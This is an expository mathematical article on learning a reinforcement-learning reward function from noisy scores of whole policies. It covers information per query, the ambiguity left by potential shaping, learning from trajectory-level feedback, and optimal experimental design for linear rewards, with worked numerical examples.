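# Learning a reward function from noisy scalar scores of policies

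## The oracle and what its scores can tell a learner

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes that number as the "goodness" of states and actions. The function is easy to write for a board game, where a win can count as one and a loss as zero. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for considerate driving, or for picking up a mug without crushing it, and an agent that maximises a slightly wrong formula may behave very badly. Reward learning is the attempt to get the function from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand.

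People can give their judgements as demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, or scores. A single score for a whole policy is probably the easiest to analyse. The learner proposes a policy, and a judge returns one number that is roughly right.

### Policies, values and scores

A policy (π) specifies what the agent does in every situation, or the probability of each action. Its value F(π, r) is the total reward it earns under the reward function r, or the expected total where chance plays a part. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest value. In a process with finitely many states, the value is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, where each weight is the average number of times π visits that state. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) build their method on this sum in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement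 Learning*.

The true reward (r*) measures how good behaviour really is. The learner does not know it, but can submit a policy to an oracle, for instance a human expert, who returns a score

y = F(π, r*) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, τ²).

Here N(0, τ²) is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance τ². Each query draws a new, independent ε, and τ is the typical size of the error. Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023) posed reward learning in this form in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*. Other papers use much the same oracle. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) assumes it for abstract "actions" instead of policies. In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026), which concerns language models, the learner submits the beginning of an answer, and the oracle returns the average reward of the answers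 that start that way, plus noise with mean zero.

Feedback of this kind is zeroth-order, meaning that the learner sees the value at the point it queried but no gradient, so it can't tell from that feedback which small change to the policy would raise the value. *Information-Theoretic Upper Bounds for Deterministic Noise in Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky, Pavlov and colleagues, 2023) mentions simulation-based design and black-box machine learning among the fields that work under this restriction. "Bandit feedback" means much the same. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who sees what the chosen machine pays out but not what the others would have paid. This is why the literature often calls the options "arms".

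A learner may choose all its queries in advance, which is fixed (or passive) querying, or choose each one after seeing the earlier scores, which is adaptive (or active) querying. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) formalises the adaptive case by prescribing the first query and making every later query a function of the answers so far. A fixed plan is the special case where those functions are constant, so the best adaptive plan is never worse than the best fixed one. Adaptive plans are harder to analyse, however, and in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) use an error bound for adaptive queries that is wider by a factor of √d than their bound for fixed ones, where d is the number of unknown parameters.

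When the queries run out, the learner has to commit itself to some policy π̂. Its excess risk is

F(π*, r*) − F(π̂, r*),

where π* is the best policy under the true reward. Bandit researchers call this quantity simple regret. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast it with cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall of every option tried along the way. In a trial on severely ill patients the cumulative kind matters, because each bad treatment harms somebody. A firm testing formulas for a face cream cares only about the formula it finally sells. Submitting policies to an expert is like testing the cream: a bad policy costs one query, the same as a good one. Bubeck and colleagues also prefer simple regret to a bare count of right and wrong choices, since a wrong choice may be almost as good as the best. Brukhim and colleagues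 combine the two ideas in their "query complexity". It is the smallest number of queries that lets some algorithm bring the excess risk below a given tolerance, with a given probability, for every reward in the class under study.

### What the Gaussian assumption asserts

The formula for y contains several claims about the judge, and real judges can break each of them.

The error is assumed to have mean zero for every policy. An expert who consistently favors one style of driving violates this assumption, and averaging the expert's scores does not remove a constant error, as Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and colleagues point out.

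The noise in the scores has the same variance for every policy, and the learner knows this variance. The first assumption is doubtful for human scorers, who are presumably surer about a crash than about a slightly jerky turn. The second seems milder, because a learner can estimate τ from repeated scores. *Open Problem* (2023) reports that, for two options whose values draw ever closer together, a method that starts without knowing the variances still matches the limit for learners who know them.

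The errors are assumed to be independent. But an expert who remembers giving a policy seven points last week will probably give it seven again, and then the second score adds little information to the first.

Finally, scores have no upper or lower limit and lie on one fixed scale, so a score of seven means the same for the first policy as for the hundredth. Brukhim and colleagues keep the true rewards between 0 and 1 but add Gaussian noise, so a score can fall outside that range. A person filling in a five-star form cannot give a score outside the form's range.

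Theorists accept all this partly because it simplifies the calculations. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) gives that as its reason for using Gaussian rewards, and adds that its lower bounds keep the same order for other families that meet a similar condition. A more principled defence is that assuming Gaussian noise is pessimistic. Park, Serpedin and Qaraqe (2012), in *Gaussian Assumption*, show that among all noise of a given variance, Gaussian noise has the smallest Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For example, if the error were always +τ or −τ with equal probability, its variance would still be τ², but a learner who saw two different scores for one policy could take their midpoint and know the value exactly, which is impossible with Gaussian noise.

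*Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) uses a weaker assumption about the scores, namely that they are correct on average and have bounded variance. The averaging result below needs little more than this and independence, while the exact formulas for divergence and bits rely on Gaussian noise.

### What a score is worth

Suppose the learner submits the same policy n times and averages the scores. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the n errors has variance nτ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance τ²/n. Its typical error is τ/√n, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many queries. Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio n/τ², the effective query count, which for Gaussian noise is also the Fisher information in the n scores. Halving the expert's noise level τ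 improves accuracy as much as making four times as many queries.

Averaging settles the value of one policy. The learner usually wants to decide between rewards, say r and r'. A score of π then comes either from a bell curve centred on F(π, r) or from one centred on F(π, r'), both with variance τ². The standard measure of how easily data separate two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over data that really come from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. For these two bell curves the log ratio at a score y is

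[(y − F(π, r'))² − (y − F(π, r))²] / (2τ²).

If r is the truth, the square on the right averages τ², and the square on the left averages τ² + (F(π, r) − F(π, r'))². The τ² terms cancel in the numerator, which leaves

KL = (F(π, r) − F(π, r'))² / (2τ²).

This is the equal-variance case of a formula in Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. More noise makes a query less informative. If r and r' give π the same value, the divergence is zero, and no number of scores of π, even noiseless ones, can help the learner decide between them. A policy doesn't have to be good to be a useful query. One that does badly under both rewards, but worse under one, can separate them better than a policy that does well under both.

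Divergences add up over queries. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that this also holds for adaptive learners if each policy's divergence is weighted by the expected number of queries to it, and their inequality gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed. To tell r from r' with at most a 5% chance of error either way, any learner must accumulate a divergence of at least 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. If the most informative policy's values under r and r' differ by τ, the learner needs at least 5.3 scores on average. If they differ by only a tenth of τ, it needs at least 530.

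One can also ask how much a score conveys in bits, without fixing two candidates in advance. Let the learner's prior belief about a policy's value be Gaussian with variance s². Before the score arrives, the learner's prediction for it has variance s² + τ², because the uncertainty about the value and the noise add. Someone who already knew the value would still face variance τ². The entropy of a Gaussian, its uncertainty in bits, is ½ log₂ of its variance plus a constant, and the information in the score is the difference between the two entropies:

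½ log₂(1 + s²/τ²) bits.

When s equals τ, this is half a bit. With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, it is about 1.16 bits, so a score gives little more information than one yes-or-no answer, even if the expert writes it to three decimal places. If the prior has variance s² but some other shape, the formula is an upper limit. Scoring the same policy repeatedly adds information slowly. A hundred scores of one policy are equivalent to a single score with variance τ²/100, which gives about 4.3 bits in the same example, while scoring a hundred policies with unrelated values once each would give 116 bits in total. However, this information is about values in general, and a learner that has to pick one policy may not need most of it.

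### Two policies a tenth apart

When the oracle has τ = 0.5, one score of each policy is little help in choosing between two policies whose true values differ by 0.1. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a learner who picks the higher scorer will pick the worse policy 44% of the time.

With n scores of each policy, the difference between the averages has mean 0.1 and variance 2τ²/n, which is 0.5/n. For the worse policy to come out ahead only 5% of the time, the mean must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving 0.1 = 1.645 × √(0.5/n) gives n ≈ 135.3, so the learner needs 136 scores of each policy, or 272 in all. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples it, to about 541 scores of each policy. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% at the original gap only doubles it, to 271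 of each.

Kaufmann and colleagues use a simpler exponential bound on the same error probability. Here it would require 300 scores of each policy, which is enough to guarantee this error rate but more than necessary. When errors are rare, though, the bound correctly describes how fast the error probability falls as scores are added. They checked this with τ = 0.5 in a million simulated runs per setting, using one pair of options 0.5 apart and another 0.01 apart. In theory, the second pair needs 2,500 times as many scores to reach the same small error probability, and the simulated error probabilities fell at close to the predicted rates.

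Adapting the choice of which policy to submit apparently does little better than scoring both equally often. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that for two Gaussian options with known variances, a fixed split makes the probability of error fall at the best possible rate, and that the split is equal when the variances are equal. If one option is noisier, it should get more queries, in proportion to its standard deviation. Stopping early can reduce the number of scores needed. A learner who knows both values and only has to work out which policy has which can stop once the evidence favors one answer strongly enough. When the permitted probability of error is small, this takes about a quarter as many scores on average as fixing the number in advance. If the values are unknown, that saving disappears as the permitted probability of error approaches zero.

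The learner's performance looks better when measured by excess risk than by error rate. A wrong choice here has an excess risk of 0.1, so at a 5% error rate the expected excess risk is 0.005. If the gap is smaller than 0.1 and the learner still uses 136 scores of each policy, it makes mistakes more often, but each one adds less excess risk. The expected excess risk is largest, at about 0.010, when the gap is about 0.046. A learner with this many scores may well be unable to tell which of two similar policies is better, but choosing the wrong one adds very little excess risk.

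### Recovering the reward and finding a good policy

The learner may want r* itself, or only a policy that does well under r*. An accurate enough estimate r̂ of r* also yields such a policy. Suppose r̂ gives the value of every policy to within e, and the learner adopts the plug-in policy, the one that is best under r̂. At worst, r̂ overestimates the value of that policy by e and underestimates the value of the truly best policy by e, so the excess risk is at most 2e.

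A reward estimate r̂ can identify the best policy without being accurate. For example, if r̂ is exactly twice r*, it is wrong about almost every value but still picks out the best policy. To find the best policy, the learner only has to get the differences right between policies that could plausibly be the best, so this goal can take fewer queries.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for somebody whose tastes it does not know. The robot can make four moves on a map that holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and it may ask the person to rate single items. A method that aims at an accurate reward would ask about all four. But only two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot can choose between them by asking only about the apple and the corn. If the person scored whole routes instead, as the oracle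 here does, the robot could compare the two routes directly, without finding out how much the cherry contributed to either score.

Their general method applies the same reasoning to information measured in bits. It finds the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then chooses the query that gives the most information about that difference. In simulated tasks, it matched or outperformed earlier methods with significantly fewer queries. Soare and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for rewards that depend linearly on unknown parameters. Their ideal allocation concentrates queries on estimating the differences between the best option and its rivals, especially the close rivals, rather than estimating all the parameters equally well. The method in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) also chooses queries to estimate gaps between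 options.

How much this saves depends on the policies available. If only a few could be best, most of the reward function is irrelevant to the choice. The learner still has to find out nearly everything when almost any feature of the reward could change the decision. A learner may also want the reward function for its own sake. Lindner and colleagues note that policies learned directly from feedback tend to transfer poorly to new environments, and they cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function describes what somebody wants more robustly than a policy does. For example, a robot that has learned only that one route is better than another will need new feedback if somebody moves the walls.

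## A two-state decision process: rewards that no score can tell apart

After somebody moves the walls, a learned reward function helps a robot only if the function is correct. Policy scores cannot always identify the correct function, even when the oracle makes no errors and the learner has unlimited queries. A process with two states and two actions shows why.

### Values as weighted sums

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Its dynamics give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. For now, the learner knows everything except the reward.

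The discounted occupancy of a policy π is a list with one number for each pair of state and action:

d_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(π is in s and takes a at step t).

These are the average visit counts that serve as weights in a policy's value, now split by action and discounted. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends working with occupancies because they simplify expressions that would otherwise involve infinite sums over time. The value is then the inner product of the occupancy with the reward:

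F(π, r) = Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs.

The example has two states, A and B. The action "stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The agent starts in A, and the discount is 0.5. If the agent never randomises and always takes the same action in the same state, it can behave in only three ways. It can stay in A for ever, which gives the pair (A, stay) an occupancy of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. It can move to B and stay there, which gives (A, move) an occupancy of 1 and (B, stay) an occupancy of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. Or it can move at every step, which gives (A, move) an occupancy of 4/3 and (B, move) an occupancy of 2/3.

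The occupancy of any random policy is a weighted average of these three. For instance, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has the occupancy obtained by weighting the three behaviours by 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. The possible occupancies therefore form a triangle whose corners are the occupancies of the three behaviours. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general result that the possible occupancies in a finite process are exactly the weighted averages of the deterministic policies' occupancies.

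The noiseless scores of the three behaviours are 2r(A, stay), r(A, move) + r(B, stay), and (4/3)r(A, move) + (2/3)r(B, move). These give three equations for four unknown rewards. A fourth query doesn't help, because the learner can already compute the value of any other policy from these three scores.

In general, scores reveal only the projection of the reward onto the span of the queried occupancies. The span is the set of all lists that can be made by scaling and adding those occupancies. A learner that queries only the first two behaviours learns nothing about r(B, move), however many times it queries them.

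### What every policy's score leaves hidden

One family of changes to the reward escapes all scores. Let Φ assign a number, called a potential, to each state, and let s' be the state that follows s. Replace the reward by

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this change in 1999 as potential shaping, and proved that it never alters which policies are best. The added terms cancel along the agent's path. The agent gains γ times a state's potential when it enters the state, and loses the whole potential one step later, when rewards count γ times as much. The starting state's potential has no earlier gain to offset it, so the value of every policy falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting distribution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the potential as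 credit assigned to states, so that the total reward of any run falls by the credit of its starting state.

If Φ averages zero at the start, the values do not change. In the example, a potential of 0 at A and 1 at B meets this condition. The table applies this potential to one possible true reward and lists the occupancies of the three behaviours.

| State and action | Stay in A | Move to B, then stay | Move at every step | True reward | Change | Shaped reward |
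|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, move | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Value under either reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | | | |

Moving to B and staying there gains 0.5 from the first change and loses 0.5 from the second. Moving at every step gains 4/3 × 0.5 and loses 2/3 × 1, which also cancel. The gains and losses still cancel if the potential is multiplied by any number, so a whole line of rewards fits the scores equally well.

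With |S| states, a potential consists of |S| numbers, and the condition at the start removes one degree of freedom. When γ is below 1, different potentials always change the reward differently. If two potentials changed it in the same way, their difference Φ would satisfy Φ(s) = γ E[Φ(s')] in every state. The largest absolute value of Φ would then be at most γ times itself, so Φ would be zero and the two potentials would be identical. Scores therefore leave at least |S| − 1 dimensions of the reward undetermined.

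Nothing else stays hidden, provided that the agent can reach every state. Suppose two rewards give every policy the same value, and call their difference δ. Under δ every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that tries all actions everywhere and so visits every state. No action in any state can then be better than another, because choosing the better one more often would raise the value. If V(s) is the value under δ of starting from s, it follows that

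δ(s, a) + γ E[V(s')] = V(s) for every action a.

Rearranging this shows that δ is potential shaping with Φ = −V, and V averages zero over the start states because every policy has value zero under δ. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same result by showing that the occupancies span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 of the reward's |S||A| dimensions, where |A| is the number of actions. A process with 100 states and four actions has a 400-dimensional reward. Scores of 301 well-chosen policies provide all the information that scores can, which leaves 99 dimensions unknown.

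### When the hidden part matters

As long as the process stays the same, this ambiguity does no harm if the learner is used only to find a good policy. Whichever of these rewards the learner chooses, the plug-in policy is also best under r*, and its predicted value is correct. Changing the starting state is also harmless, because if the agent began in B, the shaped reward would lower every policy's value by 1 and leave their order unchanged.

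The hidden part makes it harder to judge how accurate a learned reward is. The two rewards in the table differ by as much as 1 in a single entry, yet they give every policy the same score. In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) therefore replace each reward with a standard representative, which removes the effects of shaping and scale, before measuring the distance between them.

The shaped reward can fail when the learner reuses it under new dynamics. Suppose the door between the two states jams, so that "move" now leaves an agent in A where it is. Under the true reward, the agent should stay, which has a value of 0.5, because trying to move earns nothing. But the shaped reward gives 0.5 for every attempt to move, so always choosing "move" appears to have a value of 1. A learner that had chosen the shaped reward after seeing exact scores for every policy would therefore keep trying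 to move, with an excess risk of 0.5.

Changing the discount can cause a similar failure. Suppose the learner had settled on the reward with twice the shaping in the table, which gives 1 for moving out of A and 0 for staying in B. If the discount rises to 0.9, staying in A is worth 2.5 under this reward, and moving to B for good is worth only 1. Under the true reward, moving to B for good is worth 9. Skalse and Abate proved that shaping for one discount can mislead under any other, unless actions have no influence on the next state.

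The problem may come from defining rewards on state and action only. If the reward can also depend on the next state, shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each transition. It then adds nothing to a failed move that stays in A, because Φ(A) = 0. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) accordingly treats rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent even under new dynamics.

However, scores can leave more undetermined about a reward of this richer kind. While the door worked, no move ever ended where it began, so the scores did not depend on the reward for a failed move. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a strong version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Given any true reward and any two sets of dynamics, one can choose any expected values under the new dynamics for the state-action pairs where the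 two differ. Some reward has those values and still matches the true reward's expected value for every state and action under the old dynamics, so even perfect scores from the old process cannot rule it out.

Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several processes to reduce the ambiguity. This works well in the two-state example if the reward depends only on state and action. Once the door has jammed, the policy of pushing at it has value 2r(A, move). A noiseless score of that policy gives r(A, move), and the three earlier equations then determine the remaining rewards.

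### An oracle that watches one run

An expert usually can't examine a policy as such. A driving examiner watches one drive. The score is then y = G + ε, where G is the return, the discounted total of true rewards on that particular run. Its average is still F(π, r*). But G varies from run to run, and since that variation is independent of the expert's error, the two variances add:

Var(y) = τ² + Var(G).

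The second term depends on the policy. In the two-state process it is zero for the three deterministic behaviours, each of which produces the same run every time. It is about 0.06 for the coin-tossing policy under the true reward in the table. With τ = 0.5, the variance of a score rises from 0.25 to 0.31, so the learner needs 24% more scores to measure this policy's value equally well. With an expert whose τ is 0.1, the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.07, so the learner needs seven times as many scores. Even a perfect judge's scores would still have the variance of the return.

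All this assumes that the learner sees only the score. If it also sees the run, it knows which actions the agent took and when, so chance in the run no longer counts as noise and can even be useful. Scoring the coin-tossing policy itself gives only one equation, however often the learner repeats the query. But different runs of that policy have different visit counts, each of which gives its own equation, so the runs of this one policy can reveal as much as scores of all policies would.

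In a process with random dynamics, scores of individual runs can provide more information than that. Suppose the move from A succeeds only half the time, and that rewards depend only on state and action. The potential in the table now adds 0.25 instead of 0.5 to each attempt to leave A, and the average score of every policy is still the same under both rewards. But if an agent keeps trying to leave A and then stays in B, a run that succeeds at once has a return 0.25 lower under the shaped reward, while a run with one failure first has a return 0.125 higher, so a learner that sees the runs can tell the two rewards apart.

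### From whole runs to single steps

Recovering the rewards of single steps from scores of whole runs is a regression problem. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat this problem for runs of H steps without discounting. Each step's reward is random and lies between 0 and 1, and the score is the sum of these rewards, with no added error from a judge. The learner counts how often each run visited each pair of state and action. Given these counts, the expected score is the sum over all pairs of the count times the pair's unknown mean reward. The learner then uses least squares to choose the rewards whose predicted totals come closest to the observed scores, with a penalty on large rewards that keeps the solution unique while data are scarce.

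For example, let each run in the two-state process have three steps, starting in A, and ignore the noise. Four runs are enough:

- staying three times scores 3r(A, stay);
- staying twice and then moving scores 2r(A, stay) + r(A, move);
- moving and then staying twice scores r(A, move) + 2r(B, stay);
- moving three times scores 2r(A, move) + r(B, move).

The learner can solve these from the top down and recover all four rewards. The line of indistinguishable rewards disappears because the runs end. In an endless discounted process, the gain from entering a state is always offset one step later. A run that stops in B never reaches that later step, so the run's score depends on B's potential. The ambiguity would return if rewards could vary by step, because potentials could then vary too and be zero at the end.

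Efroni and colleagues measured performance by cumulative regret over K runs. A learner that afterwards picks one of its K policies at random has an expected excess risk equal to that regret divided by K, so regret that grows like √K means an excess risk that shrinks like 1/√K. Their first algorithm knows the dynamics. Before each run it chooses the policy with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. Up to constants and logarithms its regret is at most

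|S||A|H√K,

but finding that policy is computationally intractable in general. Their second algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as if the result were true, a technique known as Thompson sampling. This is fast, and raises the bound by a factor of √(|S||A|). If the learner must also discover the dynamics, the bound becomes |S|²|A|^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, provided that |S||A| is at least H. For comparison, learners that see the reward of every step can achieve H√(|S||A|K) without knowing the dynamics in advance. With 100 states and four actions, that is 20 times smaller than the first bound for whole-run scores, which corresponds to 400 times fewer runs.

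Efroni and colleagues left open how much of this gap is unavoidable, and later work suggests that much of it came from the analysis. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that depend linearly on d known features. They proved that, with known dynamics, the best possible regret is of order d√(HK), up to logarithms. A plain table of states and actions is the case d = |S||A|, where their algorithm improves on the first bound of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H. Their lower bound is for the hardest choice of features, so lower regret may be possible for tables. They report that Zhang and colleagues came close to the optimum for tables in 2025 by using tighter confidence regions for the reward.

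Liu and colleagues also asked whether it helps to cut each run into m equal segments and score every segment. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had studied this question in the tabular setting, with m = 1 for whole runs and m = H for single steps. Liu and colleagues found that m hardly affects the regret when the scores are sums. This is partly because the noise model gives each step its own error, so a score for a whole run is noisier than a score for one step but also covers more reward. A human judge's error may instead have the same variance τ² however long the segment is. The total of m segment scores would then have variance mτ², so one score of the whole run would measure the total reward better, though the segment scores would show more about where the reward came from.

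Cutting runs into segments does help when the judge gives only a verdict of good or bad. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) had shown in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that one such verdict per run is enough for the average regret to fall towards zero, though it may fall very slowly. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the chance of a good verdict is an S-shaped function of the total reward. Once the total is large, nearly every verdict is good, so the verdicts barely distinguish one policy from another. Their upper and lower bounds both contain the factor exp(H r_max/2m) × √m, where r_max is the largest reward for a step. For 20 steps and r_max = 1, this factor is about 22,000 with one verdict per run and about 9 with ten.

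Learning from sums can also take many more runs when the reward and the values of states have a more complicated form. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that learning from one score per run takes only roughly H times as many runs as learning from one score per step if the process satisfies bounded coverability, which limits how differently policies can distribute their visits. But the paper also constructs a problem in which learning from whole-run scores takes a number of runs exponential in the dimension d, while learning from step scores does not.

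The hardest case is a learner that doesn't know the dynamics and sees only the total reward, not the run. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, gave the first efficient algorithm for this case whose regret grows like √K. It works backwards from the last step, tries actions at random in the earlier steps to reach every state, and discards actions that score clearly worse than the best. The regret also grows exponentially with the length of the run, and Zhuo and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Even with two states at each step, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of |A|^(H/2) × √K. With two actions, |A|^(H/2) is about 1,000 for runs of 20 steps and about a million for runs of 40. A learner that knows the dynamics avoids this exponential growth, because it can calculate the occupancy of each policy it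 submits and regress the scores on those occupancies.

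## A reward linear in known features: how many scores it takes

Regressing scores on occupancies means estimating every part of the reward that scores can reveal, which has 301 dimensions in a process with 100 states and four actions. A designer can shorten the task by assuming that the reward depends on a few measured features. For a car these might be its speed, its distance from the car ahead and the jerkiness of its steering. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d features, the value of a policy is a weighted sum too:

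F(π, r) = x·θ.

The vector x lists a policy's discounted feature totals, which the learner can calculate from the dynamics, and θ lists the d unknown weights. Each score is the inner product of the two plus noise, y = x·θ + ε, so learning the reward is a linear regression.

### Least squares

The least-squares weights θ̂ minimise the sum of squared differences between scores and predictions. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so Σ x(y − x·θ̂) = 0, where the sum runs over the queries. Let A = Σ xxᵀ be the d-by-d matrix that adds up, query by query, the products of every pair of features. If A is invertible, the solution is

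θ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ xy = θ + A⁻¹ Σ xε.

The second form comes from substituting x·θ + ε for y. If the learner fixed its queries in advance, the error term has mean zero. The sum Σ xε has covariance τ²A, so θ̂ has covariance A⁻¹(τ²A)A⁻¹ = τ²A⁻¹, and so the predicted value of any policy x, whether or not the oracle scored it, has variance τ² xᵀA⁻¹x.

The choice of queries affects the variance of the estimated weights only through A, but the effect can be large. Take two features that a policy can set anywhere between −1 and 1. Scoring the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each gives each weight a variance of τ². Scoring (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead gives τ²/2, because each weight is estimated from both scores, the first by half their sum and the second by half their difference. Scoring two nearly alike policies, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), also gives the first weight a variance of τ²/2, but the second has a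 variance of 50τ².

No estimator can achieve a smaller covariance than least squares from the same scores without introducing bias. The gradient of the log-likelihood is Σ xε/τ², and its covariance, the Fisher information, is A/τ². The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimator can't have a smaller covariance than the inverse of the Fisher information, τ²A⁻¹, which least squares attains.

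A learner with some prior idea of the weights may prefer a little bias. Suppose it starts with an independent Gaussian belief about each weight, with mean zero and variance s². The logarithm of its belief after n scores is, up to a constant, −Σ(y − x·θ)²/(2τ²) − |θ|²/(2s²), where |θ| is the length of θ. Multiplying by −2τ²/n gives

(1/n) Σ (y − x·θ)² + (τ²/(ns²)) |θ|².

Minimising this expression is ridge regression with penalty τ²/(ns²). The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and ridge regression returns that mean. The posterior covariance is (A/τ² + I/s²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With one feature, x = 1, s = 1 and τ = 0.5, the estimate from a single score is 0.8 times the score. After 100 scores it is 0.998 times their average. Ridge regression also works when there are more features than scores, or infinitely many features, and Gaussian processes use the same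 formula.

### Choosing which policies to score

Suppose the learner has n queries and gives policy x a share ρ(x) of them. Let G = Σ ρ(x)xxᵀ, so that A = nG. The variance of a policy's predicted value is then (τ²/n) xᵀG⁻¹x, and a cautious learner chooses the shares that minimise the largest of these variances. Statisticians call these shares a G-optimal design. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that they make the largest xᵀG⁻¹x equal to d and also maximise the determinant of G.

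Most of the proof is short. The average of xᵀG⁻¹x over the queries is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is d, so the largest value can't be below d. Shifting a little weight onto policy x changes log det G at the rate xᵀG⁻¹x − d. No shift can raise the determinant at its maximum, so no policy has a value above d there.

A good query set therefore keeps the variance of every policy's predicted value at or below dτ²/n. With d = 10, τ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the variance is at most 0.0025, which is a standard error of 0.05. Guaranteeing that standard error for the process with 301 dimensions takes 30,100 scores with the same τ. The bound doesn't depend on the number of policies. It holds even for infinitely many policies if their features form a closed and bounded set, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses this version of the theorem.

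When K policies have nothing in common, each has its own feature, so d = K. Then xᵀG⁻¹x is one divided by the policy's share of the scores, and the best design gives every policy n/K scores. With τ = 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 scores per policy, or 10,000 for a hundred policies. If ten features describe the same hundred policies, 1,000 scores in total are enough. The two-state process has three dimensions that can be learned from scores and three deterministic behaviours, so the best design divides the queries equally among those behaviours.

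Finding the best shares is a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve. Finding the best whole numbers of queries is NP-hard, as *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) points out, so in practice the learner rounds the shares. Alternatively, it can efficiently approximate the best allocation of a fixed budget, because each further query adds less to the log determinant the more queries the learner already has. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property. In experiments, *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2021) found little difference between allocations computed from the worst variance and those computed from the determinant.

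An exactly optimal design may need as many as d(d + 1)/2 different policies, which is 45,451 when d = 301. If twice the variance is acceptable, the design used in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) needs at most 4d log log d + 16 policies, about 2,100 for the same d.

Suppose the features are slightly wrong, so that their best weighted sum misses some policies' true values by up to e. Even without noise, the design then guarantees only that the excess risk is at most about 2e(1 + √(2d)), or 51e with d = 301 features, and scoring the same policies again does not improve this. For some sets of policies with 301 features, finding a policy within 2e of the best takes at least 5,900 noiseless scores, and that number grows exponentially with d.

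A learner can also optimize a criterion other than the worst case. Chen and Biros (2025), in *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design*, list five common criteria, including the average variance of the weights and the average variance of the predictions. They prove that for randomly drawn features, the criterion for average prediction variance, multiplied by the noise variance and divided by the number of queries, gives the mean squared prediction error almost exactly. But the worst errors matter to a learner that will adopt the policy with the highest prediction, because they influence which policy that is.

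### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose 100 unrelated policies are equally good, and the learner has an unbiased estimate of each one's value with a standard error of 0.05. The learner loses nothing by choosing the policy with the highest estimate, but it overestimates that policy's value by about 0.125 on average, because the largest of 100 independent Gaussian errors averages about 2.5 standard errors.

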